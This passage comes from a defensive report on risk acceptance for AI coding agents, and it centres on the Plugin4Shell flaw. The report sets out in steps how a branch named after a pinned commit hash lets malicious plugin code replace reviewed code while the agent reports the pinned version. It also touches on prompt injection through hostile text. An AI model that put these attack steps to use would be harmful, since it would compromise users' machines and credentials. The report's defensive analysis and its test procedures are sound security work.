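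Delay has also become more dangerous. OpenUK, which represents Britain's open-source industry, describes an argument that attackers can turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours. If that is right, a 30-day deadline gives little protection once a supplier has published its fix. The company that accepts the risk may not be the one that bears it, because any stolen credentials would belong to its customers.

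A rule to fix everything, however, can make a team spend its time badly. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes how static analysis of Claude Code produced more than 100 findings, which the company narrowed to eight possible vulnerabilities for testing. Phoenix sells the tool it used and did not prove that the other findings were harmless. Still, a team that had to change the code for every finding before release would have less time for the eight most likely to matter.

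Fixes can also damage valid behaviour, as some of ContraFix's patches did. If a manufacturer holds back an urgent security update until it has repaired every minor defect, its customers stay exposed to the urgent flaw for longer. Nobody knows how to fix prompt injection completely, so a strict rule against all known weaknesses would prohibit nearly every useful agent.

The best policy is to require a fix before release when text from an untrusted source can give access to credentials, production data or commands outside a sandbox. For lesser defects, risk-based acceptance is reasonable if the record names an owner, a review date and a tested protection. This is close to the EU rule, under which a defect that no attacker can exploit in practice does not block a release. The US procedure can produce the same result, but only if the authorising official is willing to refuse authorisation.

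The difference between the two systems also makes sense. An agency can inspect its own network, limit the agent's access and switch the agent off. A manufacturer cannot do these things for thousands of customers, so it has a weaker claim to accept the risk on their behalf.

### Plugin4Shell and the code that actually runs

Any such decision depends on knowing which code will run. Plugin4Shell, a vulnerability in four coding agents, let an attacker replace reviewed code without changing the version the customer had approved.

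Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces, which are catalogues of download locations. A plugin can contain skills, commands and connections to MCP servers. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plugins run without a sandbox and with the user's full permissions. The user approves the installation but not each script the plugin may later run.

To stop a plugin from changing after review, a marketplace can pin it to a commit. A commit is a version of the code saved in Git, the usual system for tracking changes, and Git identifies it by a 40-character hash calculated from its contents. The marketplace records the hash of the reviewed commit, and the agent is supposed to install only that commit.

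Researchers at the security company AIR found that the agents requested the right hash but never checked what they received. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, and Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describe the attack:

1. A marketplace reviews a plugin and pins it to a commit.
2. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch (a named line of development) whose name is the pinned hash.
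3. The attacker puts malicious code on that branch and makes it the repository's default.
4. The agent tells Git to check out the hash. Git finds a branch with that name and chooses it over the commit.
5. The agent installs the malicious code and reports that it has installed the pinned version.

The attacker might be a dishonest plugin author or someone who has stolen a maintainer's account. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw. It downloaded the correct commit and then referred to it as `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's name for whatever it has just downloaded. An attacker could give the default branch that name, and Git would use the branch instead.

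AIR exaggerates in calling this the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, since malicious OpenClaw skills and the unauthorised Cline release both came months earlier. AIR also sells a marketplace and a filter for agent plugins, and says that customers using them were not affected. But OpenAI published a change that adds the missing check to Codex, so the central finding does not depend on AIR's marketing.

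Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes a one-line fix that checks which commit is in the working folder after the checkout and stops if that commit does not match the pin. AIR argues that only the agent's developer can fully restore the guarantee, because the agent interprets the pin. A marketplace can block the branch-name attack by accepting plugins only from hosts that refuse branch names resembling a hash, which in practice means GitHub, but this does not protect Gemini CLI.

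AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Their responses would lead a reviewer to different dispositions.

| Agent | Vendor's response by early October 2026 | Disposition for a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic told AIR on 17 June that version 2.1.179 fixed the flaw | Fixed, once the customer has retested it |
| Codex | OpenAI added the check in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified it on 12 August | Fixed |
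| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix that AIR or Digital Matters could find | Mitigated if the customer allows only plugins hosted on GitHub, and otherwise unfixed |
| Gemini CLI | Google said on 4 August that it would not patch the tool, which it is retiring | Unfixed with no deadline, so the customer should stop installing plugins or replace the tool |

A customer could easily have missed the fix to Claude Code. Digital Matters found that none of the nine items in the release notes for version 2.1.179 mentioned the pin check. It also found no vendor advisory and no CVE number, the identifier dependency scanners use to recognise known vulnerabilities. An agency that reopened its acceptance only after a scanner alert or an advisory would have kept using the older version.

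The customer can test the repair with a harmless plugin. The tester pins one commit, creates a default branch named after that commit's hash, adds a marker file and asks the agent to install the plugin. The test needs a Git host that permits such a branch name, because GitHub would block the attack before it reached the agent. If the repair works, the installation should fail and a normal pinned plugin should still install.

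A record that a plugin was approved at a given commit would have looked correct throughout an attack, so the person who signs an acceptance should instead have evidence of what is on the machine. A separate program can hash every installed file after installation and each time the agent starts, then compare the hashes with those of the reviewed copy. This program must not rely on the version the agent reports, which was wrong in Plugin4Shell.

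File hashes also do not detect changes to the tools on a remote MCP server that a plugin may contact, because the server's operator can make them without altering any file on the customer's machine. Nor do they cover other programs that a skill may tell the agent to download. The acceptance should therefore list the remote services the agent can use and bar the agent from running new downloads without another review.

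### What reopens an acceptance

An acceptance can become outdated even if no installed file changes. The company hosting the model may replace it, or an administrator may give the agent a more powerful credential.

| Change | Why the old decision may no longer hold | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may follow hostile text that the old model ignored, or use tools differently | Every protection that depends on the model's behaviour |
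| New prompt | It may remove a warning, or encourage the agent to act without asking | Attacks through outside text, and the approval steps |
| New tool | It may open a route from private data to the public | The data flow diagram, and combinations with existing tools |
| New permission | The same mistake may do more damage | The severity of every accepted finding |
| New dependency | The reviewed code is no longer the code that runs | File hashes, scanner results and earlier proofs of concept |

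The new model is the hardest case because the harness may need no changes. If the team accepted a risk because the old model refused the attack in testing, that acceptance should expire when the model is replaced. The new model makes much less difference when the team accepted the risk because the harness holds no credentials, which is another reason to base acceptance on controls outside the model.

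In the US, SP 800-37 tells agencies to monitor authorised systems and reconsider the risk after significant changes. An authorisation may also expire on a fixed date, but agencies with good enough monitoring can use ongoing authorisation instead, in which the authorising official reviews the risk at set intervals and after particular events. For an agent, the agency should list those events in advance and include a change of model, because a vendor might regard a new model as a routine upgrade and not warn the customer that it could affect the risk.

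Under the EU Act, a "substantial modification" is a change after release that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, the manufacturer must treat the result as a new product and assess it again. Adding an e-mail tool to an agent that only edited code could qualify on either ground. Replacing the model might qualify if the manufacturer had relied on the old one to resist attacks.

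A security fix that does not change the product's purpose does not normally count as a substantial modification. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, welcomed the Commission's final guidance partly because it reduces the risk that routine fixes will bring disproportionate compliance work. Such work would give manufacturers a reason to delay fixes.

Customers have a similar problem if they tie acceptance to an exact version. A customer that approved Claude Code 2.1.178 and blocked later versions would have kept the Plugin4Shell flaw. One that installed every update automatically would have received the fix, along with any new defect or feature in the same release. The authorising official can approve a shorter procedure in advance for updates that add no tools or permissions. The team would check the update's origin, rerun the tests for earlier findings and install it within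 a day or two. Updates that add tools or permissions would go back to the official.

The entry for each accepted finding should also include the facts that make the risk tolerable. For the invented agent in its container, the entry might read, "Accepted until 30 June, while the container holds no credentials and has no internet access." If an administrator gives the container a token for downloading private libraries, the acceptance ends that day. The agency can enforce this by having the program that issues credentials check the container against the approved configuration and refuse to issue any if anything differs.

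Some of these facts are outside the team's control, as GitHub's cache rules were outside Cline's. A fixed end date helps here because it forces someone to check the assumptions even when no alert has arrived.
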